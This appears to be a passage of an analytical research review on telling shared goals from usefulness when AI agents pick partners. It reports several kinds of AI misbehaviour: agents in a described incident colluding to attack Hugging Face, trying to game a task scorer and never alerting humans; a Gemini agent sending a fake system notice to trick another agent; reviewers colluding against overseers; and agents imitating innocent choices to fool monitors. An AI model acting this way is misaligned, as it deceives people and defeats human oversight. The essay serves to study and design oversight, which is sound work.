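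The agents' choice therefore didn't reflect the partner's willingness to form an alliance, let alone its goals. Loyalty to a model family can't explain it, since the three models come from three developers, and neither can the order of the candidates, which Zeng and Rudzicz shuffled. The agents may have expected Claude to be a skilled player. Each offer was independent of the others, so they presumably couldn't learn from earlier refusals. An observer who saw only GPT-4.1's invitations would have concluded that it had a strong bond with Claude, but the two never formed an alliance.

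A partner's willingness to collude can depend on how the offer is worded, even though its goals presumably stay the same. Claude refused both the openly unfair tools and the fair ones, so unfairness can't have been its only reason. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same secret tools without mentioning unfairness, it accepted the channel every time and the hint in 49 per cent of offers, so its refusals shouldn't be read as a settled objection to collusion. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel in 58 per cent of offers and the hint in 90 per cent. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one.

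Zeng and Rudzicz also had four small open-weight models play the games with the tools. Alliance members coordinated against the others, which produced lasting score gaps. This coordination is weak evidence of what the agents wanted when they had the hint, because in Liar's Bar the hint included an instruction not to challenge their partner. Agents with the channel had to work out their own plans.

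### Measuring collusion against a baseline

Outside a game with secret tools, it may be unclear whether a group of agents is colluding or just working closely together. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compare the group's results with what the agents achieve when nobody colludes. They assign all the agents a joint task, such as distributing software tickets or transferring patients between hospitals, and score the result with a function F. If x* is what the agents do in normal operation and x′ is what they do when some of them form a coalition, the coalition is collusive to degree Δ if

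F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ.

Suppose agents that divide up a week's tickets normally complete work worth 100, but the total falls to 88 when two of them get a private channel. The drop of 12 measures the channel's effect but doesn't show its cause. The two agents may have kept the easy tickets for themselves, or they may have made a plan the others didn't know about, which led to duplicated work. Collusion is more likely if the pair's own result improved while the total fell, but if everyone did worse, the cause may be bad coordination.

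Nakamura and colleagues therefore also measure the coalition's advantage and have another model judge the agents' conversations. When they gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to pursue any goal of their own, most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude, which the researchers call unprompted collusion. But one of their sample messages looks innocent. In it, an agent tells its partner that it is taking a high-priority job that suits its skills, and suggests that they avoid doing the same work twice. A human team would welcome such a message on its public channel. The message is suspicious because it was sent secretly, over a channel that the experimenters supplied.

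Conversations can also suggest more collusion than takes place. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose ordinary actions, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". An overseer would overestimate the harm by reading only the messages but could miss a failed attempt by watching only the actions.

Their model also shows how easily one can mistake a coalition's objective for its members' goals. It describes a colluding agent as maximising

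(1 − λ) × F + λ × C,

where C is a hidden objective that the whole coalition has in common, and λ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent pursues only the joint task, and at 1 only the hidden objective. This can be a good summary of what the coalition does. But the two sellers would also look as if they were maximising a common C, their total profit, for as long as δ stayed above 0.57. Below that, each would start to undercut the other, and the common objective would vanish although neither agent's goal had changed.

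### Why agents joined the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of agents formed a coalition that nobody had designed. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. Each had its own task and was supposed to be isolated from the rest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a member of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

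About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so choosing a copy as a partner was almost unavoidable and is not evidence of what the agents looked for. Their choices among the copies are more informative. Agents with the same task called each other "exact duplicates" and formed teams. The agent that started the main board was low on computing budget, so it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Agents that organised risky experiments recruited others that were nearly out of budget. In each case, the partner's task or resources explain the choice, since nearly all the candidates had the same weights.

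Many of the agents on the board also had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they wanted the automated scorer to pass their answers anyway. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the obstacle that united them was partly imaginary.

This common obstacle goes a long way towards explaining why they joined. METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave around the peak hour for joining the attack. An agent could have several. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. (The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and the model that produced them was GPT-5.6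 Sol, which had itself been involved in the incident.)

This would make sense even if each agent's only goal was to pass its own task. A trick that fooled the scorer would work for every agent, so one agent's success wouldn't take anything from another. The agents had even less reason to betray each other than the two sellers, who could undercut each other.

A common obstacle doesn't explain why the agents did so much work for others. With hundreds of contributors, a selfish agent could have waited for the results and used them, but METR noticed no free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and explicit trades were rare. Some also took part in experiments that could end their own runs so that the others would learn something.

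Many of these sacrifices are weaker evidence of regard for others than they seem, because the agents had little to lose. Agents often volunteered when they believed they had spoiled their own chances or when their budgets were almost gone. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing and believes that its sacrifice would let a hundred others pass, it needs to value another agent's success only one five-thousandth as much as its own to justify the sacrifice. One agent that had a large budget left, but thought the scorer would fail it anyway, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

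An agent with more to lose behaved differently. It had proposed one type of experiment and prepared to run it on itself, but called it off shortly before submitting its task because it judged the risk to its own result too high for such a small benefit. A single case can't establish how most agents weighed such risks and benefits, but one would expect this behavior from an agent that gave its own task much more weight than anyone else's.

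Helpfulness could account for the free work and the small sacrifices. Some agents called their actions altruistic in their reasoning, and others gave in to pressure. One agent promised to run a risky experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours, and apparently agreed after another agent told it the result would save hundreds. Sociology researcher Or Rubin, whose analysis appears in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), suggests that this may be sycophancy, since developers train models to be agreeable. An agreeable agent would help whoever asks, so its help wouldn't indicate that it shared the asker's goal.

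Perhaps the agents regarded the whole swarm as themselves. They spoke of a "collective", and an agent that identified with it would lose nothing by sacrificing itself. But their use of "we" is poor evidence for this, because a single agent often wrote "we" about itself. For example, the agent that called its sacrifice rational contrasted the team's gain with the loss of "our chance", meaning its own chance. The agents also chose separate names, and some began to sign their messages so that others couldn't impersonate them, so they seem to have distinguished themselves from their peers, at least for practical purposes. They may still have felt some attachment to the group, as members of a human team do.

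A related idea is that identical agents cooperate because each expects the others to decide as it does. *Liquid intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, calls this the closest thing to a consensus among people who work on AI safety, but says the evidence for it is weak. It cites Long and Teplica's games, in which models were told they were playing against themselves. Those games gave mixed results, so they neither support the idea much nor refute it. The agents' recorded reasons also provide little support, because they were mostly about the scorer rather than what a copy would do.

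Habits from training may explain behaviour that a common obstacle doesn't. OpenAI says its agents are meant to be isolated in most training and evaluation, but can delegate work and communicate in some cases. A researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. The LessWrong post *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes that OpenAI also rewarded groups of agents for joint results. Ordinary training for a high individual score should discourage an agent from giving up its own score, whereas group rewards could teach it to do so. This hypothesis is plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the training, and METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose.

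Persistence is another habit that could lead agents to collude without shared goals. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Reece (2026) quotes, one driver was that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. An agent that won't stop will eventually try whatever it finds on the board, and it may join a coalition because it has run out of other ideas.

METR's findings don't support the claim in *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the vast majority of the agents explicitly chose loyalty to other AI agents over humans. An explicit choice would require an agent to weigh the two loyalties, and a scan of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent even considered alerting a human. None of those agents did so. One thought that reporting wasn't its task, and another saw nobody to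 report to. It is hardly reassuring that so few thought of telling anyone. Some agents did restrain themselves for the sake of people outside. One declined to join because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data.

The simplest explanation is that a common obstacle brought the agents together, and that trained habits of helping and persisting kept them from free-riding. This explanation doesn't require a shared final goal, but it doesn't rule one out either, because nearly all of the agents had the same weights, similar tasks and similar instructions. It would be clearer which of these factors mattered if agents from several developers had found the same board and some had been assigned tasks they could easily solve.

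### Whether diversity prevents collusion

If agents can collude without shared goals, giving them different goals may not stop them from colluding. This matters because developers often want to use one AI system to check another. Hammond and colleagues point out that many promising approaches to safe AI rely on such systems not cooperating. In the database agent's company, for instance, the outside developer's model might review every change the agent wants to make. The company would presumably feel safer with this reviewer than with a copy of the agent, but it isn't obvious that the outside model would be a safer choice.

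Eric Drexler argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that even very capable AI systems need not collude. In his view, people can make collusion difficult by using many systems that differ in training, knowledge and tasks, limiting what those systems remember and whom they can contact, and rewarding them for finding faults in one another's work. A secret plan fails if a single participant exposes it, so each additional participant adds risk.

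Suppose a plan needs 20 reviewers to keep silent, and each does so with probability 0.9. If they are copies that all decide alike, the plan stays secret with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Adding sellers also makes collusion harder in the pricing game. If ten sellers share the same market instead of two, each gets a tenth of the cartel's profit, but an undercutter can still take 18. The minimum discount factor needed for collusion then rises from 0.57 to 0.93.

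Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and that people couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about such code. In his example, a system that secretly wants staples designs a new technology, and a system that secretly wants paperclips checks the design. The designer commits to sharing the universe equally with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve the design despite their different goals.

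A commitment of this kind removes the temptation to undercut that drives a price war. Two sellers that could verifiably bind themselves to a high price would choose only between 10 and 4, because neither could undercut the other. They could form a cartel even for a single week, whatever their discount factor. With 20 reviewers, the same kind of commitment could raise each one's probability of staying silent from 0.9 to, say, 0.999. Even if they still decided independently, the plan would stay secret with probability 0.98, and diversity would offer almost no protection.

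Drexler's position therefore requires developers to be able to build systems that differ in the ways that matter for collusion. Models with different names may have been trained on much the same text by similar methods, so they may fail to report a plan to collude for the same reason. At least one system must also notice the plan and prefer to expose it, and people must be able to recognise a true report and reward it. Developers must maintain these conditions even when it would be cheaper to let the systems share a memory or work together for months.

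Yudkowsky's position requires that the systems can verify each other's commitments, which is much harder than reading a promise. A model may not be able to predict its own behaviour from its weights, let alone another model's. The systems must also find each other, agree on how to divide the gains and expect to succeed. And each system's share must give it more of what it wants than the overseers could offer it for reporting the others. For example, a system that only wants its current review to be accurate would have no use for a share.

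The evidence from current models bears more on the conditions for Drexler's proposal than on its principle. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents communicated and METR found none that told a human, which suggests that large numbers alone don't protect anyone. But the incident hardly tests the proposal, because the agents were mostly copies, they could write to one another for days, and nobody had offered them a reward or an obvious way to report. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, a difference in disposition did block alliances, because Claude turned down every invitation from GPT-4.1. Claude's answer changed, however, with a neutral description of the same tool, and refusing an alliance is less useful to an overseer than reporting it.

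In neither case could the systems verify one another's code, so the cases don't test Yudkowsky's main assumption. Even without that ability, repeated dealings or a private channel were enough for agents with opposed interests to form cartels and secret alliances. A company that appoints a reviewer should therefore ask whether the reviewer and the database agent want the same thing, what the reviewer would gain by reporting the agent, and whether the two could make a deal that both would keep.

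## Observations that separate shared goals from usefulness

To find out whether its database agent shares a partner's goal, a company can design the candidate partners itself instead of waiting for a revealing choice. It can make sure that the most useful candidate is not the one with the same goal as the agent. Even then, nearly every choice the agent makes has at least one other possible explanation.

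### How one rival explanation spoils a test

An agent's choice of partner is strong evidence of a shared goal only if the choice is much more likely with a shared goal than without one. Its probability without a shared goal is the average of its probabilities under all the other possible explanations, weighted by how plausible each explanation is.

Suppose the database agent recruits a slow model whose goal is accurate records instead of a faster model with a different goal. If the agent also has the goal of accurate records, it makes this choice with probability 0.30. If it doesn't, it may have one of three other reasons for the choice. Figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

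| How the agent picks partners | Chance that this is its way | Chance that it then picks the slow model |
|---|---|---|
| By usefulness | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| By predictability | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| By model family | 0.1 | 0.40 |

The average probability of the choice under the rival explanations is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.052, so a shared goal makes the choice 5.8 times as probable. If swapping names ruled out family favouritism, the average would fall to 0.013 and the ratio would rise to 22.5. Including favouritism therefore lowers the ratio by about three quarters, even though it was given only a one-in-ten chance of being the reason. An observer may learn more by ruling out the strongest rival explanation than by watching the agent make the same choice again.

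### Four choices and the rivals that survive them

An agent that chooses a weaker partner with the same goal over a stronger one gives up speed or skill, so ordinary usefulness doesn't explain the choice. A desire for control might, because a weak partner is easier to check, overrule and replace. An agent that fears betrayal could therefore prefer a weak partner whatever its own goal. To test for this, the experimenter can add another weak candidate that wants only a low storage bill. An agent that cares about control should treat the two weak candidates alike, while an agent that wants accurate records should prefer the one that shares that goal.

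Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more apparent regard for recipients with more parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. The model wasn't choosing partners, but if the same preference affected its choices, picking a weak partner would be more surprising and so more informative.

When an agent keeps a partner whose usefulness has ended, the meaning depends on what the partner was useful for. Suppose the copy in finance loses the password that the database agent needed, but still corrects the finance department's records. The database agent has a reason to keep helping the copy if it wants accurate records everywhere, but not if it wants only its own tasks to score well. If the copy stops working on records altogether, a shared goal no longer gives the agent a reason to help, so continued help would suggest that the agent cares about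 the copy itself.

Even without shared goals, an agent might stay allied with a copy that has lost its password, either because the copy may get the password back and become useful again or out of habit. An experimenter can make both explanations less likely by telling the agent that the project ends today, and by giving the decision to a fresh instance that knows the facts but has never worked with the copy.

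When an agent's partner is a copy of itself and the copy's goal changes, the agent should leave if it wanted a partner with its own goal, and stay if it simply wanted to work with a copy. But it might also leave because the copy has become less predictable, since new instructions can change the copy's behavior in ways unrelated to its goal. A fair comparison would change the copy's working habits about as much without changing its goal. If the agent leaves in both cases, the goal was probably not the reason.

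The new goal should also be unrelated to the agent's work, since any agent would avoid a copy with orders to delete its files. It would help to restore the copy's old goal afterwards and see whether the agent comes back.

**Helping at a sacrifice that nobody can observe or make up for** rules out compensation and reputation as motives, but not regard for the partner, a trained habit of helping, or a sense of self that includes the partner. Cassel and colleagues' results show how hard these are to separate. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, the models comforted a subagent they managed in 43 per cent of sessions, but a struggling peer in only 14 per cent. Cassel and colleagues suggest that managers may feel responsible. But the subagent was also working on the manager's project, while the peer had an unrelated task, so a common goal or a wish to keep a worker productive could also explain the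 gap.

An experimenter can make an agent choose between its goal and its partner's welfare. For example, when the partner is no longer needed for the work, the agent might have only enough budget left to either correct a hundred records or save the partner from shutdown. An agent that mainly wants accurate records should correct the records.

How much an agent will give up to help a partner is also informative. Opus helped more when it had to give up less, so a single act of help that required little sacrifice is weak evidence of a shared goal. The experimenter can increase the sacrifice until the agent stops helping. If it stops at the same point for partners who share its goal and partners who don't, the shared goal wasn't its reason for helping.

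### Crossing copies with goals

An agent's copy usually differs from an outside model in both weights and goal. A crossed design varies the two separately by having the agent choose among four candidates with the same skill, speed, price and access. Two are copies of the agent and two run on an outside model, and one candidate in each pair has the agent's goal. The table shows how often two imaginary agents might pick each candidate.

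| Candidate | Agent that mostly wants a copy | Agent that mostly wants its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, same goal | 45% | 45% |
| Copy, different goal | 30% | 15% |
| Outsider, same goal | 15% | 30% |
| Outsider, different goal | 10% | 10% |

Being a copy triples a candidate's chance of being chosen by the agent that mostly wants a copy, whether the candidate's goal is the same (45 against 15 per cent) or different (30 against 10 per cent). Sharing the goal multiplies the chance by only 1.5 (45 against 30 per cent, or 15 against 10 per cent). This agent chooses copies 75 per cent of the time, although goals matter little to it. For the other agent, sharing the goal triples the chance and being a copy multiplies it by 1.5.

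The top and bottom rows are the same for both agents. If the only candidates were a copy with the same goal and an outsider with a different one, both agents would choose the copy 82 per cent of the time (45 of every 55 cases), assuming that the odds between two candidates stay the same when the others are absent. This is the choice agents most often face outside experiments, and repeating it any number of times would not tell the two agents apart. The middle rows do tell them apart, because each candidate there either resembles the agent or shares its goal, but not both.

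The effect of a shared goal may also depend on the candidate. Suppose an agent chose a copy that shared its goal 50 per cent of the time, a copy that didn't 25 per cent, and outsiders with and without the goal 12.5 per cent each. Sharing the goal would double a copy's chance of being chosen but leave an outsider's unchanged. The agent might care whether a partner shares its goal but believe only copies that claim to.

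A small experiment could easily miss the goal's effect. In 100 independent trials, the agent that mostly wants a copy would choose a candidate with its own goal about 60 times. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the goal's effect on the odds would run from about 1.0 (no effect) to 2.2. With 400 trials, it would run from about 1.2 to 1.8.

Several details of the set-up would matter as much as the number of trials:

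- "Same goal" has to mean the same ranking of outcomes, not just the same words in the instructions.
- The candidates should state their goals in different words, or the agent may only be matching phrases.
- A goal can look like a skill. The hosts that Wang and colleagues tested took personality as a sign of ability, so an agent may likewise assume that a candidate that "wants accurate records" is careful. Showing identical test results for all the candidates would help.
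- Agents with no assigned goal should make the same choices, to provide a neutral baseline, and some trials should swap the model names.

A search found no study that varied candidates' goals and usefulness independently and let agents choose among them, though one may exist. Two studies did part of this. Wang and colleagues let hosts choose freely among equally capable candidates, but every candidate ran on the same model and none had a stated goal. Cassel and colleagues varied the recipient's model and tested cooperative, unrelated and competing goals. But they assigned the partners, and the job changed along with the goals, so comparing the settings can't isolate the effect of the goals.

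### The same problem in coalition governments

Political scientists have studied a similar question for decades about parties that govern together. William Riker argued in 1962 that winning coalitions should be as small as possible because every extra member takes a share of the rewards, which implies that parties choose partners for their usefulness. In 1970, Robert Axelrod proposed that parties prefer partners with similar aims, those next to them on the political scale, because they have fewer conflicts of interest.

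Both theories often fit the government that forms. Suppose five parties, A to E from left to right, have 20, 15, 20, 25 and 20 seats in a parliament of 100. No two parties have a majority, and the smallest majority coalition has 55 seats.

| Government | Seats | Smallest possible? | Neighbours only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 55 | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and E | 55 | Yes | No |
| B, C and D | 60 | No | Yes |

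If A, B and C govern together, that is no evidence for either theory over the other. Either of the other two governments would be evidence for one theory over the other, much like the middle rows of the crossed design. But nobody can assign parties their seats and beliefs, so researchers have to look for such cases in the historical record.

They also need to know which possible governments did not form. Suppose that 30 per cent of the three-party majorities that formed in parliaments like this one consisted of neighbours. This would not be evidence for Axelrod, because three of the ten possible three-party majorities consist of neighbours, so parties that ignored ideology and picked at random would produce the same figure.

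Martin and Stevenson (2010), in *The Conditional Impact of Incumbency on Government Formation*, describe how their own study of 2001 dealt with this, and repeat it on newer data. For each occasion on which parties bargained over a government, they listed every combination that could have formed. With n parties there are 2ⁿ − 1, or 31 in the example. They recorded each combination's size, its ideological spread and whether it was the outgoing government, among other features. The statistical model gives each combination a score, S, which is a weighted sum of its features, and the probability that combination j forms is

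P(j) = exp(S_j) / Σ exp(S_k),

where the sum covers every combination on the list. The model chooses the weights that make the governments that actually formed as probable as possible. Because the rejected combinations appear in the sum, nobody could estimate the weights from successful coalitions alone. The crossed design works the same way, with a weight of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for being a copy and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for sharing the goal.

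The newer data began with 396 bargaining occasions in 17 European democracies, mostly between the 1940s and the 1990s. Martin and Stevenson excluded some, such as those where one party had a majority, which left 256 occasions and 65,320 potential governments, or about 255 per occasion.

In the 2001 study, a coalition that would lose its majority if any member left was about twice as likely to form as one with members to spare, other things being equal. Incumbency had a larger effect than size or ideology. The outgoing coalition was about six times as likely to form as another. Martin and Stevenson also cite work by Bäck and Dumont, in which size and ideology variables correctly predicted 12 per cent of governments, compared with 32 per cent once the model included incumbency.

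This resembles keeping an old partner, which the newer analysis shows can be misleading. When Martin and Stevenson accounted for some parties joining governments more often than their size and ideology would suggest, the advantage of incumbency fell from more than sixfold to about two and a half times. Much of what had looked like attachment between partners came from lasting, unmeasured qualities of individual parties. An AI agent that keeps returning to one partner may likewise be responding to a simple quality of that partner, such as the clarity of its messages.

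Some of the remaining advantage came from the parties' experience of working together. Coalitions of highly familiar parties were about 40 per cent more likely to form than coalitions of relatively unfamiliar ones. Similarity to the outgoing government had no detectable effect, which counts against the idea that parties mainly want to avoid new negotiations. A government that had collapsed in a public conflict between its members was a tenth as likely to re-form as one that had ended without such a conflict.

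Rules also affected which coalitions formed. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, a government can stay in office after an election without first resigning. Under this rule, an outgoing coalition whose parties hadn't fallen out was almost nine times as likely as an alternative to form the next government, compared with two and a half times elsewhere. Software that keeps the previous helper unless the agent asks for a new one could likewise make the agent look loyal.

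Political scientists can estimate a party's aims from its manifesto, independently of the partners it picks. An AI agent's instructions are the nearest equivalent, but the agent didn't write them. Even for parties, choosing an ideologically close partner doesn't establish the motive. *Models of Government Formation* (Laver, 1998) describes some models that assume politicians seek office and others that assume they seek policies. A party that wants only ministries might still choose a partner with similar policies because the two can reach a deal quickly.

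The statistical model also has a weakness that would affect the crossed design. It assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the list. *New Empirical Strategies for the Study of Parliamentary Government Formation* (2012) reports clear evidence that this assumption is false for governments and concludes that the model is inappropriate for them. It proposes a version whose weights can vary between occasions.

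Suppose an experimenter adds a second copy with the same goal to the four candidates. Under the assumption, the agent that mostly wants a copy would choose one 83 per cent of the time, up from 75. But if the agent first decides between a copy and an outsider, and then picks among the copies, the figure should stay at 75. Researchers should therefore vary the list of candidates before they treat "three times the odds" as a fixed property of an agent.

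### What choices in several settings can pin down

An experimenter can also vary what each partner would achieve. Suppose a corrected record is worth *a* to the database agent, whoever corrects it, and a point on its own tasks is worth *s*. Suppose also that the agent knows exactly what each partner would deliver and picks the one whose results are worth more to it.

| Setting | Offer it accepts | Offer it rejects | What this implies |
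|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 records, 1 point | 1 record, 2 points | s ≤ 2a |
| 2 | 2 records, 0 points | 1 record, 3 points | s ≤ a/3 |
| 3 | 4 records, 6 points | 5 records, 0 points | s ≥ a/6 |

Each choice rules out some goals. An agent that cared only about its own points would have rejected the offers in settings 1 and 2, and an agent that cared only about records would have rejected the one in setting 3. Together, the choices show that the agent values a corrected record at between three and six points. If its copy has the same values, the two agree about records but compete for points, so their goals only partly overlap.

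Amin and Singh developed the general method in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For each setting, they find the set of reward functions that would make the observed behaviour optimal. The true reward function must lie in all of these sets, so each new setting can only narrow the candidates. If the observer can construct any setting on a fixed set of situations and actions, a small number of settings is enough to recover the reward function as fully as behaviour ever allows. If only certain settings are available, choosing the one expected to reveal the most at each step works almost as well. Their example is a psychologist who learns what a mouse wants by watching it in several mazes.

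The observer can't determine the scale of an agent's rewards, however many settings they try, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. This is harmless here, because both sets of rewards rank outcomes in the same order.

An indifferent agent, which values every outcome equally, may do anything, including exactly what an agent devoted to accurate records would do. If it chose at random, 20 choices between two partners would all match a given goal only about once in a million attempts. But a fixed habit could also produce the matching choices. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally, so their method doesn't answer the objection that a planner with the right quirks can turn any goal into any behaviour.

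The observer also has to list "the database agent's task succeeds" and "the finance copy's task succeeds" as separate outcomes, and some settings have to make the agent choose between them. If the observer records both as "the agent's own task succeeds", the method will find the same reward function in each copy and suggest a shared goal.

The method also assumes that the agent has the same goal in every setting, which is doubtful for language models. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured Anthropic's interface within Claude Code but not when researchers called the model directly. There might be no single reward function that fits all of those choices. Finding none would suggest that the preference comes from the surrounding text or that the agent isn't choosing optimally.

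When an agent's goal is stable, identifying it allows predictions about cases that nobody has tested. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) aims for such generalisation to new tasks, and notes that most earlier work tried only to mimic behaviour in the settings where it was observed. For a company, the important new task may be one in which the database agent could recruit a partner against its overseers.

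### Agents that know their partners are being read

All of these tests become weaker if the agent knows what its overseers infer from its choice of partners, because it then has a reason to choose partners for appearance's sake. Suppose an agent with nothing to hide chooses a supervised partner with probability 0.9, and an agent with a forbidden plan does so with probability 0.2. The innocent agent is then 4.5 times as likely to make that choice. Once the other agent learns to imitate it, both probabilities are 0.9, and overseers can't use the choice to tell the two agents apart.

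Economists have studied when a signal remains informative even though others can imitate it. In Michael Spence's account, a degree can show employers that someone is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as earning it takes able people less effort than others. Similarly, an agent's choice of partner is weak evidence of shared goals if it would require about the same sacrifice from any agent, whether large or small.

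Let T be what the agent gains if its overseers trust it, for example through wider access. Choosing the supervised partner separates the two agents if

cost to the innocent agent < T < cost to the agent with the plan.

Suppose T is 3. The innocent agent loses 1 by choosing the supervised partner, because that partner is slower. The other agent would lose 6, because it would have to give up its plan to switch off the nightly audit. It values its plan more than the overseers' trust, so only the innocent agent chooses the supervised partner.

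The result changes if the agent can wait. If it chooses the supervised partner this week and returns to its plan next week, it may lose only 5 per cent of the plan's value, or 0.3. Imitation is then worthwhile, so the choice is no longer informative. Overseers could prevent this by making the choice binding, so that an agent that picks the supervised partner permanently loses access to the other one. They should also avoid large rewards for looking harmless. If T were 10, the agent with the plan would choose the supervised partner even if that ended the plan. That would be a good outcome, but the choice would not show whether the agent had the plan.

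A candidate that wants the agent to choose it can also easily claim to share the agent's goal when it doesn't. Cassel and colleagues saw a cruder deception when two agents shared a computing cluster. After failing to get a Kimi agent to free up space, a Gemini agent sent it a message disguised as a system notice, claiming that the simulation was over and that Kimi had a perfect score, and telling it to run a command that cancelled jobs. Agents that received such messages generally recognised that the other agent had sent them. A candidate that gave up some of its own computing time for the common goal would be more convincing, provided that a candidate without that goal would be unwilling to make the same sacrifice.

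Agents can also sacrifice their own interests because they were told to. Nakamura and colleagues instructed some coalitions in a simulated hospital to damage the joint result even at their own expense, and those that included the agent in charge of shared supplies did so. An observer who saw only the sacrifice might have inferred a common purpose, when each agent was following its prompt. Other coalitions were told to serve themselves while keeping the overall result normal. Those that included the supplies agent succeeded, and the hospital's overall result was about as good as with ordinary teams. Coalitions made up only of departments usually gained less for themselves, so the supplies agent was valuable as a partner because it controlled the resources.

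A test of partner choice works best if the agent doesn't know it is being tested, which is increasingly hard to arrange. Several models have commented on an experimenter's influence. Claude Sonnet 4 took repeated reminders of the rules as a hint about how to play, and Opus 4.6 suspected that invented benchmark figures were meant to push it towards a competitor. Gemini's false notice would have made sense only if Gemini thought another agent might believe it was in a simulation. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. They imitated real workplaces and used interactive simulations instead of fixed questions, which earlier work links to less recognition, but they didn't measure whether the models noticed they were being evaluated.

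Models can also adapt to what a study seems to be about. When Cassel and colleagues asked models to design experiments on other models, the designs included more protections for the test subjects if the request described the work as AI welfare research than if it mentioned safety research or gave no reason. This needn't be deceptive, because a good design depends on the experiment's purpose. But a model that recognizes a study of its loyalty to copies could adapt in the same way.

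An experimenter could test whether an agent chooses partners differently when it expects to be watched. In some trials, the agent would learn that its overseers review every choice of partner. In others, it would choose among the same candidates during routine work, with no mention of a review. If it picks a copy of itself much less often when it expects a review, it is probably managing how it looks. The gap doesn't show what goal is behind the choice, since an agent might hide an innocent preference that it expects people to dislike. The absence of a gap is reassuring only if the agent believed that nobody would review the routine choices.
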